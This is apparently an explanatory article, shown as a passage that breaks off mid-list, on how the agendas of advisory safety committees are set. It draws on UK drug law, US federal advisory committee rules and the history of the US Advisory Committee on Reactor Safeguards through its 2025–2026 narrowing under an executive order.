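# Who sets the agenda of advisory safety committees: the committee, the regulator or the law

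## What an advisory safety committee does and who can put a matter before it

An advisory safety committee is a standing group of outside experts that examines safety questions and advises a regulator or a minister, or sometimes a company, which may reject the advice. Governments have set up such committees for many subjects, including nuclear reactors, medicines, pesticides and recreational drugs. The General Services Administration's 2024 announcement, *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*, put the number of US federal advisory committees at about 1,000 across all subjects, not just safety.

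In the United States, section 1008 of the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees* lets agencies use advisory committees "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. Only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about the advice. Unlike a regulator, a committee with concerns about a reactor design can report them but cannot withhold the licence.

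An auditor also comes from outside, but reports whether the client met criteria set beforehand, such as an accounting standard or the company's own safety policy, whereas a committee can question the criteria themselves. An accident investigator looks into something that has already happened, so the subject of the investigation is clear from the start. Committees mostly work before anything has gone wrong, when nobody can be sure which of many files contains the mistake.

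An advisory committee cannot decide anything, so it has influence only through what it examines and what it then tells people. This is why the choice of what it examines matters a great deal. If the agenda is wrong, even excellent experts will spend their time writing good letters about things that were not a problem.

### Law, referral and the committee's own choice

A matter can reach a committee in three ways. Under mandatory review, the law requires every matter of a given class to go to the committee. Under regulator designation, the regulator (or a minister in its place) decides which matters to send, and each act of sending is called a referral. In own-initiative review, the committee takes up a matter without being asked.

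The United Kingdom's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* provides for all three routes. It created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises ministers on the control of harmful drugs. Section 1(2) provides for own-initiative review by requiring the Council to keep drug misuse under review and advise ministers whenever the Council itself thinks it expedient. Section 1(3) requires it to consider any matter within its field that ministers refer to it. Section 2(5) provides for mandatory review, because the Secretary of State may not lay before Parliament a draft order adding a drug to the controlled list, removing one or moving one between classes "except after consultation with or on the recommendation of the Advisory Council".

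Those are the provisions as Parliament first enacted them. The duty to consider referrals remains in the version in force since January 2025, reproduced in vLex's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*. Since the original enactment, Parliament has also given the Council a role in another kind of order, under section 2A. The government still refers matters to the Council. In January 2026 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs published an updated review of the harms of ketamine, which the government had commissioned in 2025.

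Mixtures like this are common. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), long had one too. An older NRC description of the committee's work lists both matters that the Commission refers to it and reviews that it may conduct "on its own initiative".

The routes also overlap. Section 2(5) of the British Act applies only when a minister wants to change a drug's legal status. A minister who is content to leave a dangerous drug's status unchanged need not consult the Council, so even a mandatory review can depend on someone outside the Council acting first. A recommendation that the Council made on its own initiative can also satisfy section 2(5). The formal route does not always show whose idea a review was, because nothing in the Act stops a Council member from telling an official that a referral would be welcome.

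### Five powers that decide what the advice is worth

The obvious power over an agenda is choosing which matters to review. This includes screening, which sorts matters into those to review in depth and those to let through. Screening is easy to overlook because a committee's published reports cover the matters it reviewed, and usually there is no report on those let through.

Framing a matter means deciding the exact question the committee is to answer, and whoever chooses the matter may leave the framing to somebody else. A council asked how harmful a drug is will write a different report than if it were asked whether the drug belongs in Class A, even with the same evidence. If the question is narrow enough, the referral can pose no risk to the person who makes it.

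The committee also depends on whoever controls its information. If it sees only a summary by the regulator's staff, it can find only the errors that are still visible in the summary. It therefore matters whether members can demand documents, whether they can talk to the engineers or scientists who did the work, and whether the papers arrive a month before the meeting or the night before.

Publication and a duty to respond together form a fourth power. Unpublished advice is easy to ignore. Publication makes ignoring it somewhat harder, and a duty to respond makes it harder still. Under such a duty, the recipient must answer the advice, usually in writing and by a deadline. The recipient can still reject the advice, but it has to give a reason, which outsiders can judge.

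Appointing members works more slowly than the other four, but may matter most in the long run. A regulator that picks everyone who votes on the agenda has less need to intervene in it directly. The power to dismiss members belongs in the same category, because a member whom the recipient of the advice can remove at any time has a reason to avoid certain subjects.

The same body need not hold all five of these powers, and the three routes describe only one of them. One committee may be free to choose its subjects but have no access to the files, while another may have to take whatever the regulator sends but be able to see and publish everything. Calling either committee "independent" is not very informative without saying which of the five powers it holds.

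### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act settles

In the United States, Congress assigned several of these powers in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. The key provision on agendas is section 1009(f) of the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022). It allows a committee to meet only if a designated federal officer or employee has called the meeting or approved it in advance, and has approved the agenda. Under section 1009(e), the committee cannot meet unless the official chairs or attends, and the official may adjourn a meeting whenever he or she judges this to be in the public interest.

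Presidential advisory committees, which advise the President rather than an agency, are the one exception Congress made to the rule that an official must approve a committee's agenda. An official must still call or approve their meetings.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) gives examples of groups the Act does not cover, including gatherings where each person advises individually and committees that a non-federal body created and the executive branch does not manage or control. A safety board that a company sets up for itself therefore has no federal official approving its agenda, and the Act does not require it to hold open meetings or make its records public.

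The statute leaves open who writes the agenda that the federal officer approves. Under a U.S. Department of Transportation charter for a committee on intelligent transport systems, the officer both prepares and approves the agenda, in consultation with the committee's chair. Under the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Bylaws* (2026), the committee's staff prepare the agenda and its elected chairman approves it, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Designated Federal Officer* still requires the federal officer's approval. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Committee Management Policy and Procedures* (2026), the officer also monitors the committee's progress and its members' performance.

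An official's approval of the agenda probably matters least for mandatory reviews. Where the law requires a committee's review before the agency can decide, keeping the matter off the agenda would hold up the agency's decision, so the official in effect controls only the timing. For a subject the committee chose itself, the power to withhold approval is close to a veto.

A committee may not meet without a charter, its founding document, which must state the committee's objectives and the scope of its activities. If the committee is discretionary, meaning the law does not require the agency to have it, the agency head can amend the charter. A discretionary committee also normally lapses after two years unless the agency renews it, which requires the agency head to declare it essential to the agency's business. If an official never rejects an agenda item, the reason may be that members know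 about these powers and don't propose items the agency would oppose.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency head appoints the members and can remove them at will, unless a statute or another founding document provides otherwise. Agencies "should" make sure that committees have adequate resources, including staff support and access to key decision-makers, which is weaker wording than a requirement. The Act's strongest provisions concern publication. Meetings are open, the public may inspect the committee's papers, and an agency head who closes a session must give written reasons. A duty to respond exists mainly for Presidential committees, where Congress must receive a report within a year on what became of the recommendations. If a committee advises an agency, any similar duty has to come from the committee's own statute or charter.

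The one safeguard for independence is that agency heads must develop procedures to ensure that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice, which should reflect the committee's independent judgment. This safeguard covers only the advice, so an agency can comply fully and still choose every question the committee answers.

### A worked example with invented numbers

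Requiring review of every matter may be no safer than reviewing only a selection. A short calculation with invented numbers shows why.

A regulator handles 100 matters a year. In 10 of them, its staff have missed a safety error. The committee has time either to review all 100 thinly or to review 20 in depth. A thin review catches 20% of the errors, so reviewing everything catches 2 of the 10. A review in depth catches 80% of the errors in the matters it covers. The yield then depends on h, the share of chosen matters that are flawed:

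errors caught = 20 × h × 0.8

| Share of chosen matters that are flawed (h) | Flawed matters among the 20 | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 6 | 4.8 |

Reviewing a selection of matters works better than reviewing all of them only if h is above 12.5%. A committee that picked its 20 matters at random would expect an h of 10%, the rate among all the matters, and would do slightly worse than one that skimmed everything. Whoever chooses the matters doesn't need exceptional judgment, but does need to achieve an h more than a quarter higher than random selection would.

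The quarter comes from the relation between effort and yield. Let N be the number of matters, p the share of them that are flawed, and *a* the share of errors that a thin review catches. Let n be the number of matters chosen for depth, and b the share of errors that a deep review catches. Selection wins when n × h × b is greater than N × p × *a*, which rearranges to

h / p > (N / n) × (*a* / b)

Here the right-hand side is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. A deep review takes five times the effort of a thin one but catches only four times as much, so the chooser's skill has to make up the difference.

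The answer depends heavily on what share of errors a thin review catches. If skimming caught only 10% of errors, universal review would find 1 a year and the threshold would fall to 6.25%, so even a lottery would beat it. If skimming caught 40%, the threshold would rise to 25%. The 10% figure is probably closer for an error buried in a long calculation, and the 40% figure is closer for a missing safety test that anyone can spot from the table of contents.

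The dispute over agendas is therefore partly about who chooses with the highest h, a question that arithmetic can't settle. The regulator's staff know which files they rushed and where an applicant pushed back, but they can't simply point to the errors in question, which are by definition ones they missed. The committee has seen fewer files but may have a better sense of how such files go wrong. Legislators also choose when they require review of a class of matters. They do so years ahead and without seeing any file, although a well-drawn class, such as designs that nobody has built before, could still have a high h.

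The sum also omits factors that could reverse the result, such as deterrence. People who know that outsiders will read every file may take more care with each one. If universal review cut the number of errors from 10 to 8, it would catch only 1.6 of them and let 6.4 through. Selection at h = 20%, with no deterrent effect, would catch 3.2 and let 6.8 through. Universal review would catch half as many errors but leave the public slightly safer, so the number of errors caught is the wrong measure of a committee if its presence changes behaviour.

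Delay, however, counts against universal review, which makes all 100 applicants wait for the committee, including those whose product would replace something more dangerous. Public trust is harder to quantify. A family living beside one of the 80 plants that nobody outside the regulator examined may not be much reassured that the other 20 were well chosen for review.

Whoever chooses the matters may also avoid awkward ones. If a regulator can choose at h = 30%, 6 of its 20 matters are flawed. Suppose it suspects that three of the six would embarrass it, and swaps them for three sound ones. Its h drops to 15% and the committee catches 2.4 errors, which is still more than the 2 caught by universal review, so the arrangement looks successful on the yearly count. But the committee can no longer catch the three embarrassing errors, each of which would have had a one-in-five chance of being caught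 in a thin review of everything.

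## The American reactor safety committee under mandatory review, 1957 to 2025

For most of its history, the ACRS had to review every application to build or operate a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. Congress imposed that duty in 1957, after the agency that licensed reactors withheld one of the committee's reports from Congress.

### The Fermi report of 1956

The committee is older than the law that made its reviews mandatory. *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), a history in Nuclear News by the committee's senior technical adviser, Hossein Nourbakhsh, traces it to 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The AEC promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. Teller called the committee "about as popular—and as necessary—as a traffic cop". In 1953 the AEC merged it with a group that advised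 on reactor sites, and named the result the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

Three years later a consortium of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor called Fermi-1 on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, a type that makes new fuel as it runs, and would be cooled by liquid metal. The design was much more complex than those in earlier applications. The committee told the AEC in an internal report that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run without danger to the public. It also doubted that the consortium could settle the safety questions on schedule, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with fast breeders.

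The AEC did not pass these doubts on to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it for Congress, although the law required it to keep that committee "fully and currently informed". The doubts came out during congressional hearings, as did the AEC chairman's plan to attend the groundbreaking for a reactor his agency was still evaluating. The AEC then offered the Joint Committee a copy of the report only if its members would keep it "administratively confidential", and refused to give the state of Michigan a copy. This account comes from two NRC historians, J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, whose work Nuclear News summarises.

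The AEC's position on the reactor itself was defensible. The consortium had agreed to run tests on the points the committee raised, so the AEC issued a construction permit and inserted the word "conditional", meaning that the owners would have to resolve the uncertainties before they could operate the plant. An agency may weigh the same facts more hopefully than its advisers do. But the AEC could not easily justify hiding the disagreement from the people who were supposed to supervise it.

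The Joint Committee responded with legislation that gave the ACRS a statutory basis, made its reports on licensing cases public and required public hearings on all reactor applications. Publication directly addressed what had happened in the Fermi case. A duty to review every application would have changed nothing there, because the AEC had consulted the committee and received a frank answer. But the duty did prevent an agency embarrassed by one public report from sending the committee fewer of the applications likely to produce another.

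### What the Atomic Energy Act put on the agenda

Two provisions of the Atomic Energy Act divide the work. Section 29, which appears as the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*, creates a committee of up to fifteen members, whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. The members choose their own chairman. They must review safety studies and licence applications "referred to" them, advise on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and on proposed safety standards, and perform whatever other duties the Commission requests. ("The Commission" was the AEC at first, and has been the NRC since it took over reactor regulation in 1975.)

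Section 182b, in the U.S. Code's *License applications*, removes most of the regulator's discretion over what the committee reviews. It says that the committee "shall review each application" for a construction permit or an operating licence for a commercial power plant or a testing reactor. Developers traditionally needed the permit first and then the licence, so a power plant came before the committee twice. Section 29 alone looks like regulator designation, because the committee seems to wait for referrals, but the NRC's regulations reconcile the two sections. As FindLaw reproduces them, these applications "shall be referred" to the committee, while an application to amend a permit or licence "may be".

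The committee therefore did not have to review applications for amendments, medical reactors, or research reactors that were not testing facilities, unless the Commission specifically referred one to it. Congress added the provision on amendments in 1962, the last time it changed the subsection. The committee's report on every application it reviewed had to go into the record of the case and be available to the public, except for classified parts.

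Neither section mentions reviews that the committee starts itself. An NRC regulation, 10 CFR 1.13, allows the committee to review particular generic matters or safety-related items at a nuclear facility on its own initiative. A generic matter is one that affects many plants, such as the behaviour of a type of valve. The regulation's wording could cover almost anything in a reactor that bears on safety. The eCFR's *Panels, Boards, and Committees* still showed this rule in July 2026, and in 2024 the NRC still listed initiating such reviews among the committee's four primary purposes.

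| Matter | Route to the committee | Where the rule stood |
|---|---|---|
| Permit or operating licence for a commercial power plant | Mandatory | Statute |
| Permit or operating licence for a testing reactor | Mandatory | Statute |
| Medical reactor, or research reactor that is not a testing facility | Only on referral | Statute |
| Amendment to a permit or licence | Only on referral | Statute |
| Renewal of an operating licence | Mandatory | NRC regulation |
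| Generic matter or safety item the committee picked | Own initiative | NRC regulation |

The right-hand column matters because the Commission can change its regulations but not a statute. It used this power to extend mandatory review when it required every licence renewal to be referred to the committee, in the provision reproduced as CustomsMobile's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The committee's right to choose its own subjects also depended on regulations that the Commission, the body it advised, could change. Section 29 offers some protection because it gives the committee a general duty to advise on the hazards of existing reactors without mentioning referral, but that duty does not guarantee a review of any particular subject.

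A 1977 amendment also required the committee to study reactor safety research and report to Congress every year. Congress repealed the requirement in 1998. In 2024 the committee was still reviewing the NRC's research, but it did so at the Commission's request and addressed its report to the Commission.

### The committee asks for fewer reviews

The committee itself soon wanted to end the compulsory review required by the 1957 law, and it recommended a change in December 1960. In July 1965 an outside panel reviewing the AEC's regulatory work reached a similar view. It wanted the committee to spend more time on novel problems and new types of reactor, and to decide for itself whether to review a given project or only some aspect of it. The committee replied cautiously in an August 1965 letter, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reprinted. The committee agreed that power reactors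 were becoming more alike, but said that applications in the near future could still pose specific safety problems, so any change should be orderly.

In 1974 William Stratton, the committee's chairman, asked the Joint Committee for an amendment letting the ACRS skip a review by notifying the Commission in writing that it was "not warranted". The Commission would still be able to require one. His testimony, preserved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a rare account of how such a committee spends its time. Over the previous six years, individual projects had taken up between 42% and 57% of subcommittee meeting days, and the rest had gone to safety guides, research and technical problems common to many plants. Stratton thought projects took up more of the full committee's meetings, perhaps two-thirds, though nobody had kept exact records.

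Stratton based his case for change on standardisation. Companies had begun to sell near-copies of the same plant, and the committee had already saved time by combining reviews. One combined review covered four reactors belonging to three utilities, and another covered five reactors belonging to two. A fresh review of the fifth copy is unlikely to find much that the first four missed. Stratton admitted that large power stations would never be as alike as airliners in a series, because sites, engineering firms and suppliers differed.

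He also gave the best argument against his own proposal, which was that the committee needed project reviews to keep up with the technology. The committee believed that some review of each project was probably still necessary, but it had a shorter review in mind for many plants. For example, a subcommittee might screen each of these plants by examining it and the regulatory staff's evaluation, then send only selected areas to the full committee.

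Stratton's testimony also showed a weakness in using legal classes to decide which reactors must be reviewed. Congress was then dividing the AEC's work between the NRC and a new energy research agency, and the draft law required review of the new agency's demonstration reactors only if they supplied power to an electric utility. That covered the planned Clinch River breeder but not the Fast Flux Test Facility, a research reactor, even though the same company was designing both cores and many components had a common design. A safety review of the test facility, which was the earlier and smaller plant, would have been useful for the breeder. The committee asked Congress to provide for a review of reactors like the test facility too.

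The AEC supported Stratton's amendment and sent it to Congress in 1974. The committee asked again in January 1975, this time through the new NRC. All of these proposals would have let the committee decide which reviews to skip, while the regulator could have demanded a review but not prevented one. A 2025 executive order and a 2026 NRC rule have instead increased the Commission's control.

### What the committee found when it chose the subject

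Core meltdown is the best-documented early case of the committee pursuing its own concern. In the mid-1960s, as proposed plants grew in power, members began to worry about what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling system also failed. The fuel could melt and break through the containment, the heavy structure designers had been counting on to keep radioactive material in and protect nearby towns.

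After the committee prodded it, the AEC set up a task force in 1966 under William Ergen, a former ACRS member. In October 1967 the task force gave a reassuring report on emergency cooling and called a meltdown improbable, but it conceded that the containment could fail if the cooling did. The committee was not satisfied, and in a February 1968 letter it recommended a "vigorous program" of research on how a large meltdown would unfold, and work on measures to cope with one.

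*Nuclear News* credits the task force and the committee's recommendations with shaping some of the most important research and regulatory decisions of the period, including the decision to estimate the probability of severe accidents. That decision led to the *Reactor Safety Study* and to probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants, in which analysts trace the chains of failures that could cause an accident and estimate how likely each one is. Manufacturers had meanwhile changed their designs. By August 1966 General Electric had offered an extra system for flooding the core at its Dresden-3 plant, along with automatic depressurisation to help the pumps get water in. Later that year Westinghouse introduced accumulators, which are tanks of pressurised water.

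The committee raised the problem of core meltdown without a referral, but the concern arose while members were reading applications for larger and larger plants. Several other general problems arose the same way, including whether a reactor's steel pressure vessel could fail. The committee had asked in 1961 whether years of neutron bombardment would damage the steel, and its worry grew after a very large heat exchanger failed during a test in 1964. When the Dresden-2 application arrived in 1965, members debated whether to treat the problem as one for that plant alone or as common to all plants. They sent the AEC a favourable report on Dresden-2 and, at the same time, a general report on pressure vessels.

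Other warnings were more closely tied to the application under review. The committee's 1964 report on Connecticut Yankee was the first to call for a study of accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core, and designers of large reactors changed their plans as a result. That year the committee also reviewed a plant proposed for Malibu, near Los Angeles, and was the first to raise the danger of a tsunami after a major earthquake. The applicant had given assurances about the containment building, but the committee also wanted the emergency power supply placed high enough and waterproofed. Opponents defeated the Malibu project, partly over its earthquake design, so nobody tested the advice there. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

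These cases are fairly good evidence that the work a committee starts on its own initiative depends on a steady supply of real files, but weaker evidence that the committee should read every file. Dresden-2 was a large jump in power over any reactor the AEC had approved before, Connecticut Yankee was among the first large plants, and Malibu was in earthquake country 29 miles from Los Angeles. A committee free to choose would probably have picked all of them. The selection of cases is also biased, because Nourbakhsh works for the committee and his history mostly covers occasions when it was right.

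Even when the committee was first to raise a problem, solving it could take years. In January 1969 a consultant to the committee asked what would happen if the emergency shutdown, known as a scram, failed after an ordinary disturbance at a reactor. The committee soon raised the question in its reports on the Hatch and Brunswick plants and recommended that the applicants study it. Five years later Stratton still listed it among the general issues taking up the committee's time, along with pressure vessels and emergency cooling.

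### The problem that reached the committee before Three Mile Island

Besides those three issues, Stratton gave reactor fuels and protection against sabotage as examples and referred to "many others", but he did not mention control room operators. According to Nourbakhsh, the committee shifted much of its attention from design and construction to plant operation only as it entered the 1980s, when it took up matters such as operator training and human performance.

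The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began in March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the system, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The law had required the ACRS to review this plant, like every other, before it could operate.

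President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, described how an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analysed, more than a year earlier, how the water level in the pressuriser could rise while the pressure fell, the combination that misled the operators. The reactor's manufacturer, the NRC and the ACRS all received his analysis, but none of them alerted the utilities before the accident.

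The committee shares the blame with the manufacturer, which could have written to its customers, and the NRC, which could have issued instructions. Both were better placed to act. Still, being able to choose its agenda is supposed to help a committee prevent this kind of failure. The committee could take up generic problems, it had the analysis, and it could have sent the Commission a public letter. The difficulty was recognising that one engineer's calculation was more urgent than the other material it had received. Fewer project reviews might have helped with that, although nothing in the episode proves they would have.

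### What became of Kemeny's proposals

The Kemeny Commission wanted to keep the committee and strengthen it. It proposed ending the committee's duty to review each application, a burden the committee had complained of since 1960. The committee would also gain two powers that few advisers have: a statutory right to intervene in licensing hearings, and the power to initiate a rulemaking, the formal process by which the NRC writes or changes its regulations.

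The two parts of the package drew different support. According to one assessment in the NRC's files, ending compulsory review would benefit both the agency and the nuclear industry, but the committee should not have the right to intervene in hearings, because taking part would reduce its independence and objectivity and its advice would no longer be collegial. This concern has some merit, since an applicant's engineers have good reason to speak through lawyers to members who have taken a side in a contested hearing. But the Fermi case had shown that a collegial adviser could do little when the agency preferred not to listen.

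The committee didn't seek all the authority it was offered either. In January 1980 its chairman, Milton Plesset, wrote to the NRC agreeing that the committee's role should be strengthened. But in its response on rulemaking, which is in the NRC's records, the committee interpreted the proposal modestly. Because it was advisory, it would recommend a rulemaking and the Commission would begin one "as a matter of course". The committee wanted a written promise that the Commission would answer such recommendations publicly within a reasonable time, for example 30 days.

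NRC staff worked out the procedure with the committee during 1980. The draft in the staff's paper to the Commission still had the 30-day limit, but the regulation adopted in April 1981 set a longer one. Under the regulation, *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the Commission has 90 days to reply in writing and say whether it intends to implement, study or defer the recommendation. If it declines or defers, it must give reasons, and both the recommendation and the reply become public.

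This duty to respond applies even to subjects the committee has chosen for itself, but the deadline covers only recommendations for new rules, so it does not apply to a letter about a defect at one plant. A second paragraph, reproduced in FindLaw's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, covers rules that the NRC's staff are already writing. If a rule concerns nuclear safety within the committee's field, the staff must let the committee advise at appropriate stages and identify issues for the hearings. Members therefore have some say in how a rule is framed before the staff have settled what it is about.

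Congress left section 182b unchanged, so review remained compulsory. The NRC's action plan after the accident had called for legislation to eliminate the committee's "compulsory jurisdiction", according to the NRC's *Task V.C*. The same page treats the item as resolved by the 1981 regulation, which did not concern compulsory jurisdiction. American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s, and the many near-identical applications that Stratton expected never came, so the matter may have lost its urgency.

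### The committee's work after 1981

With fewer new plants to review, the committee had more time for general questions. It had already taken up one of the largest seven weeks after Three Mile Island, when it recommended in a letter that there be quantitative safety goals, meaning numerical limits on the risk a plant may pose. It conceded that the numbers would be uncertain and that engineering judgment would often have to decide, but thought that numerical goals would improve that judgment. In 1980 it published a trial set of goals, and the NRC based its later safety goal policy on that work.

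In a letter of July 1991, the committee complained that the NRC was using probabilistic risk assessment inconsistently. It said staff handled cautious assumptions differently from one case to the next and neglected to deal with uncertainty. In response, the NRC set up two groups to review its practices, and their work led to a formal policy on how the agency should use such assessments. No applicant would have submitted the regulator's own methods for review, and the NRC's staff had little reason to refer them to the committee.

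The committee also improved work that others had started. The NRC had long been investigating whether debris from an accident could clog the screens through which a pressurised-water reactor draws its emergency cooling water. The committee was the first to point out that chemical reactions in the water could make the blockage worse. It also noted that larger screens, the obvious remedy, would clog less easily but might let more fibre through to cause problems downstream.

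Mandatory reviews also continued to find problems, at least in new designs. When the committee examined NuScale's small modular reactor, it worried about boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to slow the nuclear reaction. Water with too little boron could collect in one part of the vessel during some cooling events without pumps. NuScale changed the design and some of its automatic settings.

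A Nuclear Regulatory Commission compilation contains more than 1,000 reports that the committee's part-time members produced from September 1957 to December 1984, about 37 a year. In 2020, after the NuScale review, the committee assessed its own methods and recommended changes. It has since concentrated on safety issues that affect a whole design, which it expects to shorten reviews. This approach resembles the abbreviated review that Stratton described in 1974. The committee could adopt it without an amendment to the law because section 182b requires a review and a report but does not specify the depth of the review.

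Some supporters of new reactors wanted more change. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for advanced nuclear power, had suggested that the Commission systematically evaluate the committee's review process and consider how to align it with what Congress expected under a 2019 law on modernising nuclear regulation. Its next report built on that recommendation, and its proposals included having the Commission engage more with the committee and taking steps to make sure that the committee's staff were effective (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2023).

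## The American reactor safety committee since 2025: review at the Commission's direction

In 2025 the federal government took away the ACRS's freedom to choose its own subjects, going further than the gains in efficiency that some supporters of new reactors had wanted. Since that June the committee has reviewed only proposed safety standards and applications for new reactors, which the NRC regards as the committee's minimum duties under the Atomic Energy Act, and whatever else the Commission asks it to examine.

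### The executive order and the Commission's direction

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on 23 May 2025. The order requires the agency to license reactors faster and revise its regulations. Section 4(b) says that the NRC must reduce the functions of the ACRS to "the minimum necessary" to fulfil its statutory obligations, and that the committee must focus on issues that are new or noteworthy.

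An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so section 182b still obliged the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor. The committee had to drop any work beyond the legal minimum, and in June 2025 the Commission decided what that minimum was. ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025), a letter to the NRC's chairman about the committee's July meeting, describes the result. The committee would review new reactors and proposed safety standards but would no longer start reviews on its own initiative. Unless the Commission directed otherwise, it would also stop reviewing the NRC's safety research and amendments to reactor licences, including renewals.

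The Commission's view of the minimum is open to dispute. Section 29, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the committee to advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing reactor facilities". The NRC web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* quotes those words but omits existing reactors from the minimum functions, which it gives as new reactors and proposed standards. Answering the questions the Commission refers may be enough, because section 29 does not fix how often the committee must advise on existing reactors or on which subjects. But the same words could also describe a standing duty to advise on existing reactors without a referral, and the Commission, which chose the narrower reading, also receives the advice.

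The direction was also stricter than the NRC's regulations, which still required licence renewals to be referred to the committee and allowed it to start reviews on its own initiative. The committee followed the direction for about seventeen months before the Commission published a rule narrowing the committee's role in November 2026.

### What stopped and what continued

In July 2025 the committee removed from its calendar the work that no longer qualified. It dropped its reviews of five licence renewals, for the Perry, Diablo Canyon, Clinton, Browns Ferry and Dresden plants. The last two were second renewals, which can extend a plant's life to 80 years. It also dropped its review of an amendment that would let the Limerick plant install digital controls, and its reviews of two topical reports. In a topical report, a company or industry body asks the NRC to approve a method that later applications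 can cite. One report concerned ending certain routine checks on a digital safety system, and the other concerned breaks in high-energy pipes.

The rest of the list included draft guides on fibre-optic equipment and flood hazards, two other regulatory guides, meetings with the Electric Power Research Institute, and an update on the NRC's artificial intelligence activities. Some of these subjects still received a little attention. For instance, one member had already finished discussing the fibre-optic guide with the NRC's staff, and the committee stayed in contact with the staff about artificial intelligence. The committee did not mention any similar arrangement for the five renewals.

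It is hard to say how much the public lost when those renewal reviews stopped. In the transcript of NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, gave one reason to think the loss was small. Halnon, who had once worked on a renewal for the industry, recalled the subcommittee's chairman telling the applicant that he needed something to put in the report so that the committee would appear to have done its job. Halnon was speaking from memory and now leads the reform, but his account of what happens when a compulsory review finds nothing wrong is believable.

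Renewals still raise questions about ageing, because even a plant with a familiar design can age in unexpected ways. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire has concrete affected by alkali-silica reaction, a chemical process that makes it swell and crack. The committee's work on this problem continued because the Commission had referred it. Members visited the site and held a public meeting, and Halnon told the Commission in June 2026 that they were satisfied with how the owner and the NRC's staff were handling the problem. The committee could examine Seabrook because someone had already noticed the cracking and the Commission wanted advice on it. The Commission could not have referred a similar problem that nobody had noticed.

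The Commission also kept the committee involved in the restart of Palisades, a Michigan plant that had shut down, in naval reactors when requested, and in some power uprates, which are licence amendments that let a plant produce more power than its original licence allowed. The committee used to have nine or ten subcommittees. The structure published in January (ACRS, 2026) has three, for new reactors, safety standards and plant operations. The plant operations subcommittee considers only issues that the Commission has referred, and in January it had two, Palisades and the power uprates.

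### How the screening chart works

Immediately after the order, the committee drew up a screening flow chart with written guidance and put the chart on its website. A member first checks whether the matter falls within the committee's statutory duties or whether the Commission has referred it. If neither is true, the committee does not take it up. If the matter passes, members concentrate on the parts that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". The committee applies the chart to licensing applications, topical reports and proposed standards, and uses the results to set the scope of each review and its meeting agendas.

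The committee seems to apply the phrase loosely. A strict reading would exclude anything that lacked one of the three qualities, but Craig Harrington, one of the committee's three officers, told the Commission that members might have seen a component before and that a new use of it could still be "unique, novel, or noteworthy". "Noteworthy" can also be read very broadly. The committee therefore has a good deal of discretion within the two classes that the Commission left to it, and the first step of the chart restricts it more than the second does.

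The committee has also changed how it screens documents. When Halnon joined five or six years earlier, every member read a document to decide whether the committee needed to review it. Now one member with the relevant expertise reads it and makes a recommendation, which the others discuss. Halnon said the committee could clear five or six documents this way in one meeting. In July 2025 it considered recommendations on seven topical reports, and its executive director recorded the outcome in a memorandum. Most committees keep no record of the documents they decide not to review, so this practice is better in that respect.

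The discussion is better at correcting false alarms than at catching oversights. Halnon pointed out that a member may flag a feature as unique only because he or she has never seen it, and that five colleagues may know it well. They can correct that mistake on the spot. But if the member overlooks an unusual assumption on page 300, the colleagues won't catch it because they haven't read that page.

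For a new reactor, the committee looks for novel features and also considers the plant as a whole. To be safe, any reactor must control how much heat it generates, remove that heat and keep radioactive material in. Members start by asking how the design performs each of these functions and what backs it up if something fails. They also work upwards from the parts, looking for new fuels, coolants, materials, layouts and valves. They check that a well-understood part does its job within the plant but don't normally challenge its technical details. They review a novel part deeply enough to establish that it can do what the design needs. If the reactor is a near-copy of one the NRC has already approved, they apply this approach only to the changes.

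David Wright, one of the NRC's commissioners, asked whether there was a tension between reviewing the whole safety case and picking out novel parts. Harrington replied that there could be. NuScale's boron problem, which the committee found before it had this chart, is a useful test of this. Boron in cooling water is not new, so a member who screened parts one by one might have passed over it. The danger came from how the water would move through NuScale's unusual vessel. Dave Petti, the committee's vice-chairman, said that the review of safety functions acts as a check on the search for novel parts, and it would probably have led members to the boron. The check depends on members working through each function, including the dull ones.

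The chart has a different effect on regulations. In July 2026 the NRC's staff brought the committee a package of 17 changes to the rules on licensing, oversight and siting, as the transcript in NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026) shows. The staff briefed members on five topics:

- a simpler alternative to the existing quality assurance rules
- more flexible criteria for where reactors can go
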